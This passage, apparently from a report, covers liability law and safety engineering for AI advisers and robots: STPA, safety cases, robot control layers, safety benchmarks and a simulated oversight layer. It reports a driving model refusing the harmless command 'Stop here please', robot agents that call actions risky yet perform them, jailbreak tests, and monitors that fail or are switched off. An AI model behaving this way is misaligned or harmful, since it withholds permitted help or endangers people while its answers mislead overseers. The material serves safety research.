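US courts have started to apply these ideas to algorithms, with mixed results. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a risk score that helped New Jersey judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. A released defendant allegedly killed a man, and the victim's mother sued the foundation behind the score. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under the state's liability law because it was neither a physical object nor sufficiently like one. The court also treated the score's information and recommendations as outside product liability.

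The best-known early ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

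The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

If other courts adopt this approach, an injured nurse would have a better claim about the chatbot's design than about a particular sentence. The nurse could argue that the app should have asked for the patient's weight before explaining a lift, or warned users to call a colleague. A claim that the app gave the wrong position for the sling would be closer to the mushroom case. In practice, the two kinds of claim can be hard to separate, because a model's design and training determine its answers.

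### The same systems under three laws

The three laws produce some surprising combinations. Many of the entries below are inferences from the legal texts, not decisions by a court or regulator.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | FCC robot category? | Product under the new EU directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-built humanoid that dances on stage | Not automatically | Yes, if a new model | Yes |
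| Fixed factory arm | Not automatically | No | Yes |
| Person detector sold separately for warehouse robots | Probably | No | Yes |
| Dosing program that advises a nurse | Probably | No | Yes, as software |
| Program that ranks job applicants | Generally | No | Yes, as software |
| General chatbot that explains how to lift | Probably not | No | The software is; its advice is unsettled |

The FCC's category covers only one system in the table, the dancing humanoid, even though it may stay well away from its audience. The program that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk under the AI Act, but an applicant rejected because of it would usually get no compensation under the liability directive, which doesn't cover discrimination or lost wages on their own.

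## Which safety engineering practices carry over to systems that only advise

The EU's AI Act probably treats a dosing program that advises a nurse as high-risk, so its maker will have to find hazards, control them and document the results. Engineers developed most of the methods for this work on aircraft, chemical plants and other equipment that can injure people directly. One common view is that only some of these methods suit advisory systems, because safety engineering relies on five things:

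- identifiable physical hazards, such as an open elevator shaft
- a bounded operating domain, such as a maximum load
- a safe state, such as a stationary car with the brake on
- measurable failure rates, per hour or per mile
- a point where something can block a dangerous command before it takes effect

General advisory systems, such as chatbots that answer questions on any subject, often lack several of these items. On this argument, practices that depend on a missing item don't transfer, while the rest do. That is roughly right for chatbots, but each premise has exceptions, many of them from advisory systems with a narrow purpose.

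### Finding hazards in advice

A hazard doesn't have to involve a moving part, so a chatbot can create one. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump. If an advisory system shows a nurse the wrong dose, the same hazard arises one step earlier, before the nurse sets the pump.

A widely used method for finding such hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which the safety researchers Leveson and Thomas developed. It treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part breaks. For the dosing program that advises a nurse, its four steps could look like this:

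1. Define the losses and hazards. The main loss is an injured patient, and the hazard is a dose outside the safe range for the patient's present condition.
2. Draw the control structure. The program advises the nurse, the nurse sets the pump, and the patient's monitor sends readings back to both.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist that asks what happens if an action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Advice to lower the dose would be mistimed if it arrived ten minutes late.
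4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action. The monitor's readings might reach the program late, or the nurse might wrongly believe that the program checks for allergies.

Each cause leads to a requirement. If late readings are a danger, for example, the program has to show how old its data are.

All of these steps can be applied to a system without a motor. STPA can also reveal accidents in which every component works properly, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Suppose the program calculates a suitable dose at 10:00, a doctor gives the patient another drug at 10:05, and the nurse gives the recommended dose at 10:10. The two drugs together harm the patient, although the program, the doctor and the nurse each did their job correctly, and a test of the program's accuracy would find no fault.

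The premise about hazards is more convincing for harms that build up slowly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most serious failures of deployed AI look like ordinary operation and weaken people's ability to catch errors. If nurses gradually forget how to estimate a dose themselves, no single event would alert the hospital. An analyst could add this hazard to an STPA, but only after thinking of it. The paper offers a framework but doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

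People may not agree on which losses count for a general chatbot, whereas elevator engineers rarely have this argument because everyone agrees that people must not fall down the shaft. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe an influential framework for advanced AI that considers only catastrophes, meaning "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". They ask whether a known fault, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm.

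### Narrow advisers and open-ended ones

A medical adviser can have a tightly bounded operating domain. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines a program under development in the Netherlands that warns clinicians when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers know who the patients are, what data the program will receive and who will read the warning. They can describe the program's domain more completely than the lifting robot's maker can describe the robot's, because the robot has to cope with whatever a confused patient does. The premise therefore fails for narrow advisers and for some machines.

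General chatbots are harder to analyze because engineers don't know how people will use them. McDermid and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty with a car part. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows a supplier to analyze a component without reference to a particular vehicle. One member of the team advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to a single wheel or to a whole axle, in several combinations. Covering all of these uses was more complicated than analyzing one actual design. A chatbot has far more possible uses than a motor, and its users keep inventing new ones.

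Refusing to answer is not always a safe state for a system that only advises. Someone who asks whether crushing chest pain can wait until morning needs to hear that it can't, and a refusal may delay their care by hours. Refusal is even less suitable when a model controls something. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested software that lets a language model carry out a driver's spoken commands. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request.

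A better fallback for a medical adviser is to send the person to someone who can help. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which examines real conversations from four countries in the Global South, considers this when it rates an answer's safeguards from 1 to 7. The highest score requires emergency instructions, specific thresholds for action and plans for several contingencies. Safeguards count as weak if the answer omits professional help when the user clearly needs it. Weak safeguards lower the overall safety score by one or two points if the risk is at least moderate.

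Even a referral is safe only if the user can reach a doctor. An elevator's safe state also depends on its surroundings, but its designers know what building it is in. A chatbot's maker usually doesn't know how far the user is from the nearest clinic.

### Integrity levels and failure rates

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. It has four safety integrity levels, each with two sets of limits. One set applies to functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year, and the other to functions needed less often.

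| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use | Chance of failing when needed, in rare use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

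Engineers choose the level after assessing the risk. Suppose a machine would seriously injure someone about once a year without protection, and its owner will accept one such injury in 500 years. The protective function may then fail at most once in 500 times it is needed, which puts it at level 2.

Researchers can measure failure rates for advice as well as for machines, counting failures per answer instead of per hour. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients, 888 answers in all. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Those models are now old and the percentages may have changed a great deal, but the method still works.

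Applying the measurement to a chatbot in ordinary use is harder. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports high-risk errors in 12.0% of answers when models had no documents to consult, 9.6% when they used a standard document retrieval system, and 2.6% when they received clean evidence. A valve's failure rate also depends on conditions such as temperature. Its manufacturer can state a permitted range for those conditions, but nobody can do the same for everything that users might type or upload.

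Proving that unsafe answers are rare also requires checking many answers. If physicians checked 222 answers and found none unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is unsafe, they would have to check about 30,000 and find none unsafe, and the result might not hold after the next update.

The hourly bands fit even worse. Suppose a service gives 100 medical answers an hour, 5% of them are unsafe, and one unsafe answer in 1,000 injures someone. That makes 0.005 injuries an hour, 500 times the upper limit for level 1. If ten times as many people used the service, the hourly figure would be ten times as high, but each user's risk would stay the same. A rate per answer is more informative for a system that serves many people at once.

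Integrity levels can also set how carefully software must be developed and checked, and this use transfers more easily to systems that only advise. McDermid and colleagues explain that for software, a higher level mainly means more rigorous development and deeper checks. A hospital could reasonably demand more evidence for a program that recommends chemotherapy doses than for one that suggests meal times, without assigning an hourly failure rate to either. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in the levels that AI companies set for their own models, but those levels mostly describe a model's capabilities, while an integrity level describes how dependable a safeguard has to be.

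### Stops, limits and filters

Runtime limits check a machine while it operates and override its decisions if necessary. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop before it can touch a person who is walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second, a speed that machinery standards commonly assume. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect the person and start braking, and then slows by 2 meters per second every second. The gap it needs is the distance that both of them cover before the robot has stopped:

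gap = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a)

Here w is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed, t is its reaction time and a is its braking rate.

| Distance in meters | Robot at 2 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, before braking | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Robot, while braking | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Person, until the robot stops | 1.92 | 1.12 |
| Gap needed | 3.32 | 1.57 |

Halving the robot's speed cuts the gap it needs to stop in time by more than half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A simple limiter can therefore let the robot travel at 2 meters per second in an empty aisle, slow it to 1 meter per second as someone approaches, and stop it if the person is closer than 1.57 meters. Real limiters add a margin for sensor error. The limiter needs only a distance and a speed, so it works whatever the reasons for the robot's route.

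A simple check can also block some advice before the user sees it. A dose calculator can block the display of any dose above a set number of units, much as a pump can block its delivery. The premise about blocking commands therefore fails for advisory systems whose output is a number with a known safe range.

A chatbot's maker can filter the model's output before the user sees it, but the filter has to account for who that user is. "Take two tablets" may be correct for an adult and dangerous for a small child. Engineers can calculate a machine's stopping distance, but they have no similar formula for how close a sentence is to causing an injury.

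Adding filters helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. McDermid and colleagues suggest assessing AI safeguards for common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one in 10,000 will get past both. But if they learned from similar data, and the second misses a fifth of what gets past the first, one in 500 will get past both, 20 times as many. Aircraft designers have long dealt with this problem by giving backup systems different designs, and chatbot makers can do the same.

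An emergency stop typically either cuts a machine's power at once or brakes the machine first and then cuts the power. A company can switch off a chatbot too, but people will continue to act on advice they have already read, so the company would also have to warn them, as a carmaker does when it recalls a faulty model.

### Safety cases, incidents and changes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw it as a diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller ones. For the dosing program, the main claim might be that the program is safe enough for adult patients on one ward. The smaller claims could be that its advice is rarely wrong, that nurses catch most of its mistakes, and that a cap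 prevents the worst doses. Test results would support each claim, and the argument would explain why those results are sufficient.

This format works for advice as well as for machinery. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot because it requires a stated use, and an argument about the chatbot's use on one ward provides little evidence about its advice to a farmer or a lawyer.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on tests of a finished model. They write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because no plane crashed during tests. Their safety case would cover everything from the choice of training data to the system's retirement. Developers would keep a hazard log, which records each known hazard and what they have done about it, and a named person or organization would decide whether to accept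 the remaining risk. Under the British principle they describe, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, so whoever is responsible for it has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Without this work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only serves to approve what the company already planned to do.

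Incident reporting requires someone to notice the harm and connect it to the system. A robotaxi company knows when one of its cars hits something, but a chatbot's maker rarely learns what a nurse did with an answer, and the nurse may never suspect that the answer caused an injury. People who manage the social and ethical risks of AI products, interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), said they had no rigorous way to find such harms after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

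Makers can at least record near misses. McDermid and colleagues discuss a Google DeepMind framework that aimed to keep the number of incidents below a set level. They point out that any number above zero would be highly undesirable for the most severe harms. The target makes more sense if an incident means that a safeguard was triggered, because several other safeguards would still have to fail before anyone was hurt. A chatbot's maker can easily count blocked answers, but the count leaves out dangerous answers that no filter recognized, so it can't replace reports from users.

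Change control means assessing a change before making it and repeating any tests it might affect. This is harder for a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model. According to the study of language models in cars, such companies have little control over how the model was trained and little access to its technical details. A hospital could insist on a fixed version of a model and run its own tests before accepting a new one. The chatbot's use can also change without an update, for instance when nurses who used it for lifting advice start asking it about drugs.

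### What transfers

The table separates advisers with a narrow purpose from general chatbots, because the breadth of a system's use affects many of the results.

| Practice | Narrow adviser | General chatbot | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Transfers | Transfers | It records problems and responses, whatever kind of system has them |
| STPA | Transfers | Transfers with changes | Both have controllers and feedback, but people disagree about which chatbot harms count |
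| Safety case | Transfers | Transfers with changes | The argument has to name a use |
| Change control | Transfers | Transfers with changes | The model's supplier may change it, and users keep finding new uses |
| Integrity level as a degree of rigor | Transfers | Transfers with changes | The worst likely harm depends on the use |
| Incident reporting | Transfers with changes | Transfers with changes | Harm usually happens where the maker can't see it |
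| Automatic limits on output | Transfers, for numbers | Transfers with changes | A filter has to judge meaning |
| Emergency stop | Transfers with changes | Transfers with changes | Switching off the system doesn't withdraw earlier advice |
| Failure-rate bands | Transfers with changes | Does not transfer | A rate means little without stated conditions of use |
| Limits on speed, force and distance | Does not transfer | Does not transfer | Nothing moves |

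*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* made a similar comparison in the other direction, examining which parts of AI governance still apply when a system gains a body. Of the survey's 24 illustrative elements, two carry over unchanged and 17 need reformulating. The other five, including physical safety and hardware auditing, have no counterpart in ordinary software. Most practices apparently need some adjustment in either direction, and those that can't carry over mainly concern hardware.

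### Attempts at transfer

Several research groups have tried these methods on software that has no machinery. Their studies show that the methods produce useful lists of hazards, but not that using them reduces harm.

The interview study by Rismani and colleagues recorded 30 practitioners' first impressions of two safety engineering methods. The practitioners worked at six companies, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2022. The interviewer introduced each method for about five minutes and then discussed it for ten. The example for STPA was a new surgical technique, and the example for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) was a car tire. In FMEA, analysts list the ways each part or step can fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

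Participants liked the structure that both methods provided, but doubted that either would work well on a system with many uses or no defined use, such as a large language model. They also expected resistance inside their companies, which reward product teams for launching products. One product manager said that involving engineers would require the company to "dramatically change the incentive structure". None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, so the study is better evidence about these obstacles than about how well the methods work.

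The same group then applied both methods to software that generates images from text. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such software. They analyzed how developers prepare the training data and combine the model with filters, and how a filmmaker might use the finished product. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. The paper's counts add up to 47 failure modes from FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions from STPA, with some overlap between the lists.

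Some of these findings would be hard to get from testing the model alone. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also delete new English words, including those that particular social groups use. The researchers also used STPA to identify problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements too late for another to use them. However, they had no comparison group that brainstormed for the same number of hours, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

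*From Silos to Systems* tests the partial-transfer argument most directly, because it compares an advisory system, an acting system and a general one. Rismani and colleagues analyzed the sepsis warning, a learning program under development in Canada that sets insulin doses automatically, and, again, an image generator. They drew three control diagrams for each system.

The search for unsafe control actions needed little change for any of the three systems, but the researchers had to change the definition of losses much more. For the sepsis warning, the losses included a clinician's time and reputation and the patient's privacy, as well as the baby's life. For the image generator, they included creativity and diversity. The researchers also added a type of cause that conventional STPA doesn't usually consider, in which retraining, updates or new uses outpace the existing safeguards.

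The control diagrams also had to allow for a component's role to change. The sepsis warning program supports clinicians when they are free to ignore it, but the researchers treat it as a controller if the hospital requires clinicians to follow it. In that case, an analyst who relied on the label "decision support" would draw the wrong diagram. One researcher led all three analyses, although colleagues and outside experts checked the results.

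More recent work has applied STPA to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a purely advisory tool that uses a language model to help safety engineers find hazards. It found that the tool could produce two documents with different versions of the model without indicating this, or email a report with unresolved errors. Someone could also tamper with a system's description and so steer the tool's analysis. Each of these hazards led to a safety requirement, and several are ordinary change-control problems.

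In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can alter the company's own software. They chose not to use FMEA because it examines parts separately and can miss dangers that come from how the parts interact. They found that slow monitoring can make an otherwise sound safeguard useless, and that companies' public documents often don't identify who is responsible for a safety decision. They built the scenario from public information, so it doesn't describe any real company. They acknowledge that different analysts could reasonably find different hazards, which would be a problem for a regulator who wanted two inspectors to reach the same result.

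Safety cases have had fewer practical trials. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* sketches one for an advanced model that might deceive its developers or help someone make weapons, but it draws on published research instead of assessing a particular product. In the driving study, Feakins and colleagues tested an actual system. They wrote a safety argument against delayed steering, then gave 30 spoken commands to each of four models, which are now old. Three averaged between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds to turn speech into an action. The fourth averaged 17.5 seconds for its part of the work and once took 103 seconds.

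The researchers concluded that the argument was incomplete because the evidence did not support several of its claims. This is a good result for the method, since a safety case should show when a system isn't ready. The researchers also point out that thirty commands are far too few to estimate how often such failures would occur on the road.

### How far system safety reaches

Researchers who know safety engineering well disagree about what its limits mean for general-purpose AI. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology takes the broadest view, arguing in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that system safety, the branch of the field that includes STPA, has dealt with software for decades and should cover every kind of AI. Dobbe's earlier chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats safety as an emergent property that depends on how people, organizations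 and technology work together. No model, however reliable, can have this property by itself, so Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

On this view, the missing operating domain is a reason to restrict a chatbot's use and does not excuse its maker from safety engineering. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf similarly proposed that developers define an operating domain for an AI system, as carmakers do for self-driving cars, because nobody can evaluate a general model's risks across an unlimited number of applications.

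"Oxymoron" seems too strong, since people accept other general-purpose tools, such as kitchen knives, without analyzing every use before they are sold. But a knife's dangers are obvious to its user, while a chatbot's wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so Dobbe's argument is much more convincing for medical advice than for help with a birthday poem.

McDermid and colleagues take a middle position. They distinguish "downstream" safety, which assesses a product where people will use it, from "upstream" safety, which assesses a general model before anyone has decided on a use. Upstream work covers harms beyond physical injury, such as political manipulation, and has to keep up with much faster development. They observe that the dangerous capabilities AI companies test for, such as skill at cyberattacks, are neither hazards nor failures in the traditional sense. The closest match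 is what engineers call a particular risk, such as a bursting aircraft engine that cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. McDermid and colleagues consider the upstream and downstream approaches useful to each other, though they report that traditional safety engineering has struggled to adapt quickly enough to AI.

The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can usefully assess a model before knowing its use. Dobbe and Khlaaf have the better argument about the nurse's chatbot, because the danger of a wrong answer about lifting depends on the patient, the ward and whether a colleague is nearby. But a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous almost wherever people can use it, so developers have good reason to test for that ability before release. That test would not show that the model's lifting advice is safe, so the hospital would still need its own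 hazard analysis.

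## General-purpose models and software agents connected to machines

A hazard analysis of a chatbot can go out of date within an hour, because someone can connect the unchanged model to a machine. Suppose a nurse asks a general-purpose model at nine o'clock how to lift a patient, and reads the answer on a screen. At ten, a technician gives the model a list of a lifting robot's commands and connects the model's replies to the robot's software, so the next reply about lifting makes the robot move the patient.

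Current products make it easy to connect a general-purpose model to a machine. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a short document on one model's design and limits, describes a planning model for robots based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The planning model accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers connect it to a robot by declaring the robot's controls as "tools", functions the model can call in its replies. It can call Google Search in the same way. In their demonstration, the model directed a four-legged robot to fetch a snack.

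A model that writes only text can therefore be part of an informational system or a physical one, depending on what receives the text. For example, if the model writes "raise both arms 20 cm", a robot's software can carry out the instruction, whereas a screen only displays it.

A rule for the model would have to apply in the same way at nine o'clock and ten o'clock. That suits properties that stay with the model, such as how easily someone can trick it into following a harmful instruction. A rule for the system could treat the two times differently, but only if something alerts people that a new system exists. The technician's connection is the obvious signal. A hospital could require a hazard analysis before anyone gives a model a new tool, just as it would before replacing a pump's controller. A rule for the deployment could then specify who may approve the connection. The analysis could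 be brief for a tool that only reads the robot's battery level and much longer for one that moves its arms.

### The layers of a robot and their deadlines

Many robots use a slow model to plan and a faster one to produce movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a pair. The planning model, ER 2, talks with people and manages tasks that last several minutes. A vision-language-action model moves the body by converting images and instructions into motor commands. A smaller action model runs on the robot's own computer, so it doesn't have to wait for a network. On November 10, Google DeepMind released a newer action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable.

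In the lifting robot, the planner would divide the transfer into steps, such as "slide the left arm under the knees", and send them to the action model one at a time. The action model would use the latest camera images to turn each step into a short series of movements. A conventional controller would convert the movements into motor current and reject any that exceeded its limits on force or speed.

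A robot arm's controller typically updates every 1 to 10 milliseconds, according to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). The other times below and the hand speed of half a meter per second are illustrative.

| Layer | Time for one decision | How far the hand moves meanwhile | Safeguards that suit the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | 1 second or more | 50 cm or more | Refusals, a short list of tools, human approval |
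| Action model | 0.1 second | 5 cm | Limits on the movements it may request, expiry of old commands |
| Controller | 1 to 10 milliseconds | 0.5 to 5 mm | Limits on force, speed and position |
| Separate protective stop | Depends on the stopping distance | Depends on the robot | Its own sensors and circuit |

The planner is too slow and too imprecise to be the last safeguard. Hansen and Xu tested how well ER 2 finds the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 milliliters per second, that error means pouring about 48 milliliters too much or too little. The model correctly judged which fifth of a task a robot had reached 57.4% of the time. That may be good enough to decide when to retry a step, but not to decide that a patient is securely in a wheelchair.

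Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 also halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby, and resumed work only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the ability of its models to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A hospital should therefore treat this ability as an addition to a separate protective stop. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier version, describes layered protection in which the AI triggers low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. Those systems protect people from the AI's mistakes only if they also work when the AI fails to trigger them.

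Another way to limit the planner is to deny it any direct control. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a design in which a language model plans the mission, but only conventional code can command the robots. In a simulated search with a drone and a wheeled robot, the code kept the wheeled robot waiting until the drone had reported a validated sighting of the victim, whatever the planner proposed. The planner's instructions and the code's checks come from the same written specification, so an engineer can't update one without updating the other.

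Controllers and conventional code don't recognize what the robot is handling, so a robot can stay within every limit on force and speed while handing a child a pair of scissors.

### Safe answers and safe movements

Researchers use "semantic safety" to mean avoiding harm that depends on what kinds of objects and people are around a robot. Recent tests show that developers can't test for it by asking a model questions, because the model's actions don't reliably match its answers.

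*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) compares a model's answers with its actions in the same scenes. Its test, LBJ-Bench, has 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones, all set on a simulated tabletop. In one scene, a cat is in the path of a microwave door that the model is told to close. Some instructions mention the danger, while in other cases it is visible only in the image. The simulator determines whether harm occurred, so the score doesn't depend on how the model describes its behavior.

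The researchers tested twelve agents that use vision-language models to control the robot by calling motion tools. Ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of attempts when controlling the robot. Harm was most common when only the image showed the danger. In about half of the harmful attempts, the agent never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

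An agent that doesn't refuse a task may fail at it or find a safe way to do it, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harm. Even so, an inspector would have approved most of these agents after only asking them questions, but few after watching them work.

The researchers also tested eight vision-language-action models, which almost never refused. They caused little harm only because they could rarely complete the tasks, and additional training on the tasks made them more harmful. An action model's good safety score can therefore disappear as the model improves, so evaluators also need to report how often it succeeds at harmless tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) addresses the same problem with paired scenes that test whether a model can distinguish actions it can perform from those it should refuse.

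Google DeepMind's series of tests, called ASIMOV, has moved in the same direction, from questions toward actions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced version 2.0, which has three parts:

- Injury: the model reads a scenario and judges the physical risk. The scenarios draw on a source that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year.
- Constraints: the model sees images and has to follow safety instructions for a particular robot, some of them based on international robot standards.
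- Video: the model has to recognize danger as it develops.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, version 2.0 revealed three gaps. Models understood danger better in text than in video or action. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. The smaller models that fit on a robot scored lower than large ones in data centers, which is a problem because a robot with a tight deadline may have to rely on a small one.

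ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. Parada explains that it tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. ASIMOV-Jailbreak came out on November 10 and tests resistance to people who disguise unsafe requests as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company gave a figure of 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for ER 2, but did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new test. If the two figures are comparable, the share of successful attacks fell from 18% to 0.5%. That would be a large improvement, but it concerns deliberate misuse. People can also make unsafe requests by accident, for example by asking a robot to close a microwave door without having seen the cat inside.

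Two other tests from 2026 include physical robots. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot, and uses it to evaluate six leading general models and two commercial robot services. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) applies the same safety rules at three levels. The model first gets written commands with made-up sensor readings, then a stream of simulated data with realistic delays and occasional tool failures, and finally control of a humanoid. Comparing the levels could show how well cheap text tests predict a robot's behavior, which would help regulators decide when to accept text tests.

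Some errors happen before the model makes any judgment. In the earlier study of voice commands in cars by Feakins and colleagues, a driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane". During one model's run, the speech software produced an empty transcript, and the model still chose to change to the left lane. The fault lay in how the system handled missing input, so no test of the model's written answers would have revealed it, and a newer model could also receive an empty transcript.

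### An experiment with oversight during movement

A model might fail to refuse a dangerous action, so designers can add a separate layer of software that checks what the model does. Qin and colleagues built such a layer and tested it in simulation on a robot arm with a mobile base.

The agent can't move the robot directly. It has to request a named skill, such as grasping, along with settings such as force and location. A layer between the agent and the robot checks whether the skill is permitted and the settings are within limits, and it can reduce the speed or force instead of refusing the request. Once the robot starts moving, the layer monitors it and can pause it, return it to an earlier safe position or call a person.

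The rules depend on where the robot is working. Qin and colleagues used six skills and four sets of rules, one each for a relaxed simulation, a real robot, a space shared with people, and testing. They ran 1,000 trials for each method. Half included a forbidden request. In the other half, something went wrong during a permitted action, such as a person walking into the workspace.

The comparison included versions of two earlier designs, AutoRT and RoboGuard, that Qin and colleagues rebuilt themselves. Both check an action only before it starts.

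| Method | Forbidden requests blocked | Violations detected during movement | Violations that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before starting | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
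| Full oversight layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The full layer was no better than the two earlier designs at blocking forbidden requests. It did better after the robot had started to move, when those designs detected nothing. For the lifting robot, all three could check that a lift is allowed, but only the full layer could detect halfway through that the patient has grabbed the bed rail.

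However, the detection figures are weak evidence about real robots. The simulated monitor noticed each violation with a probability that the researchers set for each environment, so its 61.3% detection rate largely reflects their choices. When they raised the setting to its maximum, detection rose to 96.4%. A more sensitive monitor would probably raise more false alarms, but the researchers didn't report how many.

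The monitor did worst at detecting people who came too close, at 24.8%. By design, it checked for them only under the rules for shared spaces. An operator who selected the wrong set of rules would therefore switch off the most important protection, even if the software worked correctly.

The drop in continuing violations from 100% to 22.2% may also overstate the value of monitoring. When Qin and colleagues set the monitor's sensitivity to zero, 79.6% of violations continued, compared with 100% under the other methods that detected nothing. Something besides detection seems to explain part of the drop.

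The experiment also simulated human approval, granting it at random, so it tested whether the layer enforced the approval requirement but not how well people judge requests. The layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval and rejected none of the 493 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues expect some false rejections in practice, where the line between permitted and forbidden actions is less clear.

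The checks before a movement took less than a millionth of a second in nearly all cases. On a real robot, passing messages between programs would typically add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call, which fits within a controller's cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds. For reactions that have to be faster than a millisecond, Qin and colleagues recommend leaving safety to the controller or to a hardware interlock. Their layer also needs an agent that requests separate skills. If a single network turns camera images directly into movement, there may be no request to check, and the limits have to apply to the movement itself.

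An oversight layer can fail too. If this one crashes, the robot stops, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge could cause harm when time is short. The lifting robot would stop with the patient in the air. A layer can also miss the same things the robot misses. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes an action model and a safety layer that both rely on one camera. When a pallet blocks the camera's view, the safety layer confirms the action model's mistake. Additional sensors or a fence would help more there than a better model.

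### Three borderline systems

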